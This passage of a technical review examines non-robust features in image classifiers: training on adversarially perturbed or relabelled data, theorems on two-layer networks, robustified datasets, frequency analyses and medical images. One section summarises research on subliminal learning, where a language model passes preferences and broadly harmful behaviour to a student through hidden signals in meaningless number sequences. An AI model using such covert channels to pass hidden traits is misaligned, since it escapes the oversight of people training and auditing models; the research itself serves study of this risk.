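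In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations are needed. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set, more than Ilyas and colleagues had obtained with D_det.

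Wallace explains this as distillation, which normally means training one model to imitate another model's outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained model and contain information about how it makes decisions, which the new network can partly recover. On this reading, learning from adversarial examples is a special case of learning from a model's errors.

He also showed that the training images don't have to come from the task. A network with 99.1% accuracy on handwritten digits labelled the pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels reached 91.04% accuracy on real digits, or 94.5% after Wallace adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match the digits.

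His third example has no useful features. He placed 32 points at random in a square, gave them random labels, and trained a small network until it classified all of them correctly. He then moved each point just far enough to change the network's answer, and trained a second network on the moved points and their new labels. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Those labels were random, so it had roughly copied the first network's decision boundary rather than learned a real pattern.

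Engstrom and colleagues accept the word "distillation" but argue that the new network must be copying features. It cannot be copying the original model's weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. The copied features must also be useful on ordinary images, or the new network would do badly on the test set. They apply the same explanation to Wallace's CIFAR-10 result. A half-trained model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse in a field a frog. A new network that learns this association from such errors will recognise some real frogs.

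They do not think the example with 32 points applies to image classifiers. A simple boundary in two dimensions can be recovered from a few points, but a deep network can represent so many functions that even a large set of its predictions may not determine which one it computes. As evidence, they cite a study that failed to reconstruct an 18-layer network from its predictions on random noise. Nakkiran's non-transferable adversarial examples are further evidence, because a new network trained on them does not learn the original model's decision boundary, even though their labels match that model's predictions.

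The two experiments also differ in where their labels come from. In Wallace's, the labels came from the trained model, so they contain information about it. In D_det, a fixed rule determined the labels before the attack. They would be the same whichever model was attacked, so all the information about the model is in the perturbations. Wallace's finding that networks can learn from wrong labels without perturbations is compatible with the D_det finding that they can learn from perturbations even when the labels are wrong.

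The distillation reading is still partly right, because the new network learns features that the first network used. Those are only some of the features in the data that predict the class, and a different kind of first network might have used others.

### When a two-layer network provably learns from perturbations

Kumano and colleagues gave the first proof that a network can learn from adversarial perturbations alone. They studied two-class problems and networks with a single hidden layer, trained for an unlimited time. They assumed that the training images, treated as vectors, are almost perpendicular, meaning that x_n · x_k is close to zero for any two different images.

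An earlier theorem shows that under these conditions the trained network classifies a new image z by the sign of

B(z) = Σ λ_n y_n (x_n · z)

where the λ_n are positive weights. Each training image votes for its own label, and its vote is larger the more it resembles z. The gradient of B with respect to z is

s = Σ λ_n y_n x_n

This is a sum of all the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. An L2 attack towards the target t therefore adds the perturbation

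δ = ε · t · s / ‖s‖

Each perturbation is thus a faint blend of the entire training set. It can contain information about the classes and still look like noise, because thousands of superimposed images do not resemble any one of them.

Suppose a second network trains on the perturbed images with labels t_n and ends up with weights λ′_n. If the perturbed images are also nearly perpendicular, it classifies z by the sign of

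B′(z) = Σ λ′_n t_n (x_n · z) / Σ λ′_n + ε · B(z) / ‖s‖

The part before the plus sign comes from the mislabelled images, and the part after it comes from the perturbations. The perturbation on image n contains the label t_n as a factor, and training multiplies it by t_n again. Since t_n² = 1, all the perturbations push the second network in the same direction, towards the first network's prediction. If the labels are random, the contributions of the mislabelled images mostly cancel out. With enough images and enough values in each input, the second network agrees with the first except on inputs that closely resemble a few training images.

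The formula also makes it clear why D_det is the stronger test. Let all the weights be equal and let μ be the average of y_n x_n, which is half the difference between the class averages if the classes are equally common. The formula becomes

B′(z) = average of t_n (x_n · z) + ε · (μ · z) / ‖μ‖

With random labels, the average shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows. The perturbations then decide the answer however small ε is, whether or not μ · z is a robust feature. With swapped labels, t_n = −y_n, the average equals −μ · z, and

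B′(z) = (ε / ‖μ‖ − 1) · (μ · z)

The second network is right only if ε is larger than ‖μ‖, which is also when μ · z is non-robust by the formula for linear features. In this simplified case, a network can learn both robust and non-robust features from perturbations with random labels, but only non-robust ones with swapped labels.

The main theorem of Kumano and colleagues concerns random labels. For swapped labels, they also had to assume that standard classifiers rely on non-robust features. Their other conditions are also far from practice. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so at most 3,072 of them could be exactly perpendicular to each other. The theorem also requires the perturbation budget to shrink as the training set grows.

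Kumano and colleagues also analysed what happens when an attacker adds the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. Their theory predicts that this makes learning easier, and no training image can contain a background or shape that happens to fit its label. In experiments, networks trained on perturbed noise reached 28% to 33% accuracy on real MNIST digits and 26% to 30% on Fashion-MNIST, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10 they stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that noise may be too different from natural photographs for the network to learn features that work on them.

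In a second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) dropped the condition on the images. The new theorems hold for any data distribution, perturbation budget and training time, and for an ordinary one-step gradient attack, but they require a very wide hidden layer. Each weight in such a network changes so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model around its initial weights. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values, and for CIFAR-10 that square is about 9.4 million before any other factors. In experiments on synthetic data with 100 input values, however, 100 hidden units were enough.

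The perturbation in this setting is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder that becomes relatively small as the number of input values grows. Training images similar to the attacked image get larger weights. For each network there is a simplified score that approximates its output, and the two networks give the same answer for an input z with high probability if three conditions hold:

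- The first network's simplified score is far enough from zero.
- The second network's simplified score is far enough from zero.
- The two simplified scores have the same sign.

The last condition is close to the conclusion itself, so how widely the result applies depends largely on how often that condition holds. It is easiest to satisfy when z is similar to most training images of one class and dissimilar to most of the other. An input that correlates positively with half of the signed images y_n x_n and negatively with the other half may not satisfy it. More input values always make the first two conditions easier to satisfy, while larger budgets, more images and longer training help only up to a point.

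Both papers explain how a network can learn from perturbations about classes it has never seen correctly labelled. They explain less of the CIFAR-10 result. The only features in the theory are blends of raw training images, whereas deep networks build more abstract features over many layers. The theorems also show only that the second network agrees with the first, which may be inaccurate. Kumano and colleagues state that they do not consider whether the features in the perturbations are robust, so their proofs support the idea that perturbations contain class features but do not show that these features are non-robust.

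### Hidden signals that need a shared starting point

Language models can also learn from data in ways that people cannot see. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these sequences came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. A later version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that a teacher can also pass on broadly harmful behaviour this way.

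Subliminal learning closely resembles training on D_det. In both cases, a trained model leaves a signal in data that looks meaningless or misleading to people, and a second model learns from it. But *Subliminal Learning* reports that the effect occurs only when the teacher and the student started from the same trained base model.

A theorem in the same work suggests why. If a teacher and a student start with the same weights and the teacher moves a small step away, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs also moves its weights towards the teacher's. The student then behaves more like the teacher on unrelated tasks. A small experiment with MNIST shows the same effect in image classifiers. A student learned to recognise digits with over 50% accuracy by imitating extra outputs of the teacher, unconnected to the digit classes, on random noise images. It failed when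 the two networks had different initial weights.

The signal in subliminal learning depends on how a particular set of weights responds to training, so a network with different weights cannot learn from it. The networks in the D_det experiment start from new random weights and can even have a different architecture, yet they still learn to classify ordinary images. The perturbations must therefore contain something that separately trained networks respond to in the same way. This is strong evidence against the idea that D_det works by passing on the peculiarities of one model's weights.

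Subliminal learning in language models may be more fragile than the first results suggested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The size of this addition depends on its rank. In one test with a Qwen model, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

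It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given to a language model before a conversation. When Nief and colleagues removed the prompt that the student had seen in training, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. Their results concern preferences in fine-tuned language models and do not challenge the theorem or the MNIST experiment. But they sharpen the contrast with adversarial perturbations, because the D_det result has held across different architectures, norms and research groups, although its size varies.

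However, two networks can share more than a starting point. The networks in the D_det experiments were all trained by similar methods on images from the same source, and most image classifiers of the time had broadly similar designs. The D_det networks' ability to learn from each other's perturbations could therefore come from patterns in the photographs, shared tendencies in how such networks learn, or both.

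## Whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the learner

Changing the images while keeping the training method fixed is one way to separate the photographs' contribution from the learner's. Ilyas and colleagues did this by rebuilding CIFAR-10 to keep mainly the features that a robust model uses. If the original photographs are partly why networks become vulnerable, standard training on this robustified dataset, D_R, should produce a more robust network than standard training on the original images.

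### Rebuilding images from a model's features

Nobody can remove chosen features from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Let g(x) be the list of activations in its next-to-last layer, which count as its features. They rebuilt each training image x, with label y, in three steps:

1. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
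2. Change its pixels by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to g(x).
3. Save the changed image with the label y.

No perturbation budget applies here, so each pixel may take any valid value. The goal is a dataset in which every feature f that the robust model uses is as useful as before, and every other feature is useless:

E[ y · f(x) ] = its value on the original images, if the robust model uses f

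E[ y · f(x) ] = 0, otherwise

Matching the activations serves the first condition. The random starting image serves the second, because whatever the gradient steps leave unchanged comes from an image whose class is unrelated to y, so it cannot help predict y. This works only if matching the activations does not also change features that the robust model ignores, which Ilyas and colleagues had to assume.

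The control was a second dataset, D_NR, built the same way but with a standard model as the filter. Images in D_R resemble the target image x, so their labels look right to people, but images in D_NR still look like the random starting image, so most of their labels look wrong.

The table gives robust accuracy on ordinary test photographs under PGD. The L2 results come from the original study and the L-infinity results from the 2026 replication by Crawford and colleagues.

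| Training | L2 0.25 | L2 0.5 | L-infinity 3/255 | L-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 4.5% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, D_NR | 0.8% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Standard, D_R | 48.2% | 21.9% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 82.5% | 70.9% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The networks trained on D_R also classified about 85% of unmodified photographs correctly in both studies. Ilyas and colleagues got similar results when the new network's architecture differed from the filter's, so the images do more than encode one model's weights.

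### What D_R shows about the dataset

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. Networks given standard training on D_R became fairly robust to small perturbations. In their reply to commenters, Engstrom and colleagues presented this result as a counterexample to the view that an ingredient of standard training, such as the optimiser or the ResNet design, makes networks vulnerable whatever the data.

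The argument is valid, but it refutes only a very strong claim. A dataset of all-black and all-white images would also yield a robust classifier. D_R is more informative because the test uses ordinary photographs, but the images in D_R come from an adversarially trained model. The experiment shows that training on such data can give a new network some of that model's robustness. It does not show whether such data could be obtained without adversarial training.

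It also carries over only part of the robustness. At an L2 budget of 0.25, Ilyas and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 77.3% on the rebuilt training images, 62.5% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images. About half of this decline comes from a failure to generalise to new images, and the other half from the difference between rebuilt images and real photographs.

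Under attack at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, the network trained on D_R has 2.0% accuracy, the same as the network trained on D_NR, while the adversarially trained network has 61.6%. This does not contradict the original results, since 8/255 allows perturbations with a much larger L2 norm than either L2 budget does. But a network that had learned only the robust model's features, and computed them the same way, should have been about as robust as that model.

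### Optimising the data for robustness

D_R is one recipe, and a better one might close the gap. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, treated the training set itself as the thing to optimise:

min over D_train of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; D_train), y ) ]

Here f( · ; D_train) is the model that results from standard training on D_train. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, except that the outer minimisation changes the images instead of the weights. For a deep network this would mean tracing the effect of every training pixel through an entire training run. Tsilivis and colleagues avoided this by using the neural tangent kernel, which gives the trained model in closed form:

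f(x) = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

X is the set of training images, Y is their labels, and K is a measure of similarity between images. The adv-KIP method attacks this model with PGD on a batch of real images, adjusts X and Y to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and repeats. Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the finished dataset. They also built their own D_R from an L-infinity robust model and tested both datasets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

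| Network | adv-KIP, PGD | adv-KIP, AutoAttack | D_R, PGD | D_R, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 67.03% | 0.00% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 49.06% | 0.89% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 53.18% | 0.27% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 0.20% | 0.00% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

Under PGD, the simple network trained on the adv-KIP data looked more than twice as robust as an adversarially trained one, which scored 31.49%, but AutoAttack fooled the adv-KIP network on every image. PGD overstated its robustness because the network was overconfident. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. These networks gave correctly classified images a p so close to 1 that PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Other attacks still worked.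 On the simple network trained on D_R, the part of AutoAttack that uses the cross-entropy loss left an accuracy of 52.2%, while each of the other three attacks reduced it to less than 0.1%.

Later work has not closed the gap either. Much of it is on dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images. Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, optimised synthetic images so that standard training on them moves a network's weights along the path that adversarial training took. Copying the path directly lowered accuracy without improving robustness, because the weights change too abruptly in adversarial training, so the team had to smooth the path first. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, gave extra weight to the images that are easiest to attack. Under PGD at 2/255, a quarter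 of the usual budget, their CIFAR-10 networks reached 29.1% accuracy with 10 synthetic images per class and 27.0% with 50. Such small datasets also limit accuracy on unmodified images (48.3% and 64.7%), so these figures do not show what a full-sized dataset could achieve.

### How much of D_R's robustness is real

The AutoAttack results might suggest that training on D_R never produced any robustness. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the public version of the dataset, which Ilyas and colleagues built from an L2 robust model. At an L2 budget of about 0.5, the four networks trained on it scored between 0.2% and 6.9% under AutoAttack, far below the original 21.9%.

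However, they trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and shifting the training images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that adding random flips and crops raised the AutoAttack accuracy of their network, trained on an L2 version of D_R, from 8.2% to 19.5%. Its accuracy on unmodified images rose by only four points, to 81.8%. The 19.5% is close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues, who also used augmentation, had measured with PGD.

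The original result therefore seems roughly right for the budget at which Ilyas and colleagues reported it. D_R gives modest robustness to small perturbations, but the much higher PGD scores at 8/255 do not reflect real robustness. The dependence on augmentation fits poorly with a purely data-based account, since changing the augmentation more than doubled the robust accuracy obtained from the same dataset. Architecture matters too. The same adv-KIP images produced a PGD score of 67% in one network and 0.2% in another, and Tsilivis and colleagues could only guess that the ResNet learns different features.

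### Non-robust features come back

Crawford and colleagues investigated why the D_R network falls so far behind the robust model. They compared each perturbation's effect on separately trained copies of the network and found that, at 8/255, most successful attacks manipulated features that the copies shared. This is evidence against the explanation that the network learned robust features but remained open to adversarial examples that carry no useful feature.

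They checked this by repeating the construction with the network trained on D_R as the new filter, building a second-order dataset from its activations. If that network had kept the robust model's features, the new images should have resembled their targets, as those in D_R do. Instead, the new images looked much more like their starting images, as those in D_NR do. Evidently, changes that people can barely see were enough to match the activations of a network trained only on robustified images.

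This is a visual comparison of sample images, but it fits the collapse in robust accuracy. It is also to be expected, because robustness depends on how a function responds to images near the training images, and D_R constrains the function mainly at the training images themselves. Standard training accepts any function that labels those images correctly, whether or not it is stable nearby. The artificial feature f′, which a change of half a brightness level reverses, was an extreme case of the same problem. A real network can be unstable in less contrived ways, such as by detecting a shape through the fine pixel patterns that accompany it.

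Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset does not determine a unique set of features, because features also depend on how a network processes its input. They add that robust features may be partly made of non-robust ones, in which case no filter could keep the robust features and discard the non-robust ones. Another possibility is that the gradient steps that created D_R left faint patterns in the images. The new network's non-robust features would then be present in D_R, contrary to the assumption behind its construction. The second-order dataset cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

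### Learners that never see the labels

All the networks so far learned from labelled images. In their 2023 paper, Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features remain useful to learners with other goals. They compared supervised learning with three methods that need no labels:

- In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar activations to two altered versions of one image and different activations to different images.
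- In masked autoencoding, it learns to fill in missing patches of an image.
- In diffusion, it learns to remove random noise from an image.

They trained each kind of network on robust and non-robust datasets made with supervised models. They then froze the network, trained a linear classifier on its activations with the dataset's labels, and measured the accuracy on ordinary photographs. Relative usefulness is this accuracy divided by the accuracy of the same method after training on the original images, so a value of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

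| Dataset and learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four methods | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a class. The mark is useful for classification, but nobody would call it a real feature of the object. They define a feature as truly useful only if it helps under every learning method.

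Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well between three supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks. This limits the earlier finding that separately trained networks are vulnerable to the same perturbations, because those networks had all learned from labels.

The comparison in the table is not fully even. Li and colleagues let the robust images change without limit but restricted changes to the non-robust ones to an L2 norm of at most 0.5. The robust images therefore show the target object, while the non-robust images show an unrelated object with a faint pattern on top. Supervised training rewards a network for detecting that pattern, because only the pattern predicts the label. Learning the pattern barely reduces the loss of a network trained to fill in patches or remove noise, because the pattern accounts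 for a tiny share of the pixel values. These two methods may therefore score low partly because the signal is faint. They also used different architectures from the supervised network.

Contrastive learning gives a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10 because it used the same ResNet-18 architecture. The non-robust features kept 43.3% of their usefulness. A contrastive network in the same study classified 78.5% of ordinary images correctly, so this corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, well above chance.

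The separation between methods is also only partial when measured with attacks. Perturbations computed from the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the activations away from those of the original image, lowered it to 33.2%, so some of the poor transfer came from the choice of attack. The usual supervised attack lowered it to 0.8%.

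Li and colleagues then did the reverse, extracting non-robust features from the self-supervised networks. Features from a contrastive network let a new contrastive network reach 60.0% accuracy, but a supervised network reached only 18.7% with them. Features from a diffusion model let another diffusion model reach 31.1% and a supervised network 14.1%. The masked autoencoder was an exception, because its features worked almost as well for contrastive learning (21.7%) as for masked autoencoding (22.2%). Self-supervised methods therefore use non-robust features too, but different methods find different ones, with some overlap.

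### Existence, use and universality

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three claims: that photographs contain fragile but predictive patterns, that a particular kind of learner uses them, and that every learner uses them.

None of these experiments undermines the evidence that non-robust features exist. A network trained on D_NR, where most labels look wrong to people, classified 87.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A pattern's correlation with the class is a property of the photographs, even if a contrastive network ignores the pattern. The comparison with backdoors fails here because someone has to plant a backdoor, whereas non-robust features help classify unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues can reserve "feature" for patterns that serve many purposes, but this stricter definition does not refute the original one.

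There is also good evidence that standard supervised networks use such patterns, although how much varies with architecture and training. The results on D_R show that networks still find other patterns after these are removed from the data, at least as far as anyone has managed to remove them.

The claim that every learner uses non-robust features is false, and adversarial training is the clearest counterexample. Ilyas and colleagues trained standard and adversarially trained networks on the same photographs with the same labels. At an L2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 0.0% with standard training and 70.9% with adversarial training. Neither this result nor the self-supervised results count against the position of Engstrom and colleagues, who expressly disclaim the view that adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset. It may still be true that any learner whose training does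 not reward robustness will pick up some fragile patterns, though not always the same ones.

Changing the learner has also improved robustness far more than changing the data. Standard training on D_R raised robust accuracy from zero to 21.9%, less than a third of what adversarial training achieved on the original photographs at the same L2 budget. Making the D_R images also required an adversarially trained model.

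## What non-robust features consist of and how they act on ordinary images

Networks can learn classes from the perturbations in D_det, but these perturbations look like static to people. Researchers have proposed two accounts of what they contain, either fine detail that people overlook or small parts of patterns that people recognise.

### Fine detail that people cannot see

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. A sky that fades slowly from pale to deep blue has a low spatial frequency, while the weave of a cloth has a high one. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow to rapid. A low-pass filter removes the rapid waves and leaves a blurred picture, while a high-pass filter removes the slow ones and leaves only fine detail, which is usually faint because most of the variation in photographs is slow. Fine detail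 is an obvious candidate for a non-robust feature because people hardly notice it and a small perturbation can overwrite it.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered photographs. Images with only the high frequencies were too faint to show any visible pattern without amplification, but the networks still reached about 50% accuracy on them, compared with 76% for the same architecture on full photographs. With only the low frequencies, the images looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was above 30%.

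These networks had nothing else to learn from, so the result shows that photographs contain predictive fine detail but leaves open whether ordinary networks use it. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on complete CIFAR-10 images. They present eight test images that it classified correctly from the full picture and from the high frequencies alone, but wrongly from the low frequencies alone. To a person, the low-frequency version looks almost the same as the original. They selected these images, so the examples do not show how often this pattern of classifications occurs.

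They also trained new networks on one part of the spectrum and tested them on ordinary images. Low frequencies gave 62% to 77% accuracy, depending on the cutoff, but high frequencies gave only 9% to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. The high-frequency result looks much worse than the ImageNet one, but Yin and colleagues filtered their test images too, whereas these networks were tested on images with strong low-frequency content that was missing from their training data.

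### Why "non-robust" does not mean "high-frequency"

Non-robust features seem to include more than high-frequency detail, because a network made less sensitive to such detail gained only a little robustness. Wang and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by smoothing the small grids of weights that a trained network's first layer slides across the image. Accuracy under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network did better on both counts, with 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on clean images.

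Yin and colleagues found a likely reason. Their standard CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to added waves of every frequency except the very lowest, so an attacker who cannot use fine detail will find other weaknesses. Adversarial training made the network more resistant at high frequencies but less resistant at the lowest. Accuracy under one kind of random noise rose from 67.7% to 82.8%, while accuracy in artificial fog, which varies gradually across an image, fell from 90.0% to 72.6%.

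Much of the evidence for the high-frequency view also comes from CIFAR-10, which is unusual. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. These were mainly high for standard CIFAR-10 networks but low to middle for ImageNet networks, even without adversarial training. When the researchers deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by about 35 on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had little or no effect on ImageNet accuracy. This is compatible with the 50% accuracy from fine detail alone, because fine detail can predict the class and still be redundant when the rest of the image is present.

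The frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the model as well as the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations concentrate at low frequencies when the attacked network relies on low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, perturbations still lowered accuracy substantially after a filter had removed either their high or their low frequencies. Frequency therefore describes some non-robust features in some datasets, but it cannot define non-robust features in general.

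### Small parts of recognisable patterns

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suggest that many non-robust features are fragments of things people recognise. A network might detect a dog partly by the texture of its nose. On its own, that texture means little to a person, and a small perturbation can change it, but it is part of the dog's larger shape. The alternative is that non-robust features are artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to anything recognisable in the picture.

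On an image that contains only robust features, a network that had learned only unrelated artefacts would find nothing useful, but one that had learned fragments of larger patterns might still recognise some of them, because the fragments come with those patterns. Springer and colleagues trained networks on their own versions of D_rand and D_det, then tested the networks on images rebuilt from a robust model's activations, as in D_R. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9, a low-resolution set with the same nine classes as restricted ImageNet. In the table, ε is the L2 budget used to train the robust model.

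| Test images | CIFAR-10, D_rand | CIFAR-10, D_det | ImageNet-9, D_rand | ImageNet-9, D_det |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |

The D_rand networks clearly beat guessing, but robust features may have leaked into their training data. The D_det networks avoid this problem, and on CIFAR-10 they beat guessing by only three or four points. Even this small margin is some evidence for fragments, because robust features lower a D_det network's accuracy. The ImageNet-9 results are about twice the 11% expected from guessing evenly among the classes, but this baseline is only rough if dogs dominate the dataset, as they do in restricted ImageNet.

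The test also has the same weakness as D_R. If rebuilding leaves faint artefacts in the images, a network could score above chance without having learned any fragments. The experiment makes it plausible that some non-robust features are entangled, but it does not establish how many are.

Comparing networks provides a second line of evidence. One network might learn a dog's nose and another its ear, while both respond to the whole dog, so robust features should be more widely shared than non-robust ones. Springer and colleagues rebuilt test images from one network's activations and had a separate, standard ResNet-50 classify them. It classified 58.3% correctly when the first network was standard, and 79.9% when it was slightly robust, trained with an L2 budget of 1/16. Targeted adversarial examples made for a slightly robust network also transferred to other architectures far better than those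 made for a standard network, which mostly failed. These attacks had an L2 budget of 2, four times the usual one.

### Non-robust features in medical images

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues looked for the same effect in medical images. They used five datasets of small images from the MedMNIST collection, covering tissue samples, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. For each dataset, they built a training set like D_rand, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and trained a new network on it. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes do not dominate.

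Networks trained only on the relabelled images did much better than chance on all five datasets. On tissue samples they reached 59.2%, where guessing gives 11%. On the two-class task of detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, they reached 81.6%, close to the 83.7% of an adversarially trained network. A larger perturbation budget of 8/255 changed individual scores but not the overall pattern.

Because the targets were random, some of this accuracy may come from leaked robust features, as on CIFAR-10. The chest X-rays may be an exception because they have only two classes. If the researchers required each target to differ from the true class, it was always the other class. The targets then followed a fixed rule, and leakage cannot explain the 81.6%.

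Mouton and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained networks on clean images and on images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, changed contrast and JPEG compression.

| Dataset | Standard, clean | Robust, clean | Standard, corrupted | Robust, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

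Across the datasets, adversarial training lowered scores on clean images by 2 to 12 points and raised them on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points, except on the chest X-rays, where corrupted-image scores didn't show that gain. Under corruption, networks trained only on non-robust features fell to slightly above chance on every dataset but the chest X-rays, where they still did well. A feature that an attacker can easily reverse may therefore survive ordinary blur or noise.

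The researchers attribute the losses on clean images to missing non-robust features, although adversarial training may also generalise worse for other reasons. The gains under corruption are averages, and the fog result on CIFAR-10 shows that they depend on which corruptions are included. The study did not train any networks on corrupted images, which could have narrowed the gap. Images from a hospital with a different scanner would be a more realistic test than artificially corrupted ones.

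### Errors on images that nobody has attacked

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that non-robust features can mislead a network on unmodified images as well as help it. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one, trained with an L2 budget of 1, on the 50,000 unmodified images of the ImageNet validation set.

| | Robust model right | Robust model wrong |
|---|---|---|
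| Standard model right | 66.14% | 10.00% |
| Standard model wrong | 4.28% | 19.57% |

The jammed set is the 2,140 images that only the robust model classified correctly. In six pairs of models with mild training budgets, such images made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the total, while those that only the non-robust model classified correctly made up 8.3% to 12.3%. The proposed cause of the non-robust model's errors on the jammed set is a natural jammer, a non-robust pattern in the image that points to the wrong class.

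Two experiments support this reading. In the first, Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail with a low-pass filter, and the standard model then classified 31.8% of the jammed set correctly. In the second, they combined the fine detail of jammed images with the coarse structure of images that both models had classified correctly. The standard model assigned only 0.17% of these hybrids to the wrong class it had given the jammed image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine detail causes errors only when it is aligned with the image it came from.

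### How much of the recovery is selection

The 31.8% is hard to interpret because the standard model's accuracy on the jammed set is zero by construction, so any change to its predictions can only raise it. Likewise, accuracy on images that the model got right can only fall, and the filter reduced it from 100% to 85.1% on the images that both models had classified correctly. Filtering corrected about 680 jammed images and made the model misclassify about 4,900 of the others.

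Two standard networks also disagree at a similar rate. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same ResNet-18 architecture twice on ImageNet. The first network was right and the second wrong on 6.44% of validation images, compared with 4.90% for the ResNet-18 jammed set. The robust model's lower accuracy leaves fewer images that only it gets right, but this does not fully explain the difference. The jammed set is 26% of the size expected if the two models' errors were independent, compared with 30% for the two standard networks. The size of the jammed set is therefore not evidence that non-robust features cause the errors.

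In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 very different ImageNet models, including an adversarially trained one. Nearly all classified the same 46.0% of images correctly and another 11.5% wrongly, so differences between models came from the remaining 42.5%. Many of these images are probably close to a decision boundary, where almost any small change could alter the prediction.

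The jammed set behaves much like a sample of images with borderline predictions. After a crop that removed 2% of the edge pixels, 738 of the 2,140 images left the set and 873 new ones entered. Jammed sets from different architectures overlapped little. On images in the set, the standard ResNet-50 gave its wrong answers an average probability of only 52%. Borderline predictions would produce the same pattern without any jammers, though Zhang and colleagues interpret the turnover as vulnerability moving from one image to another.

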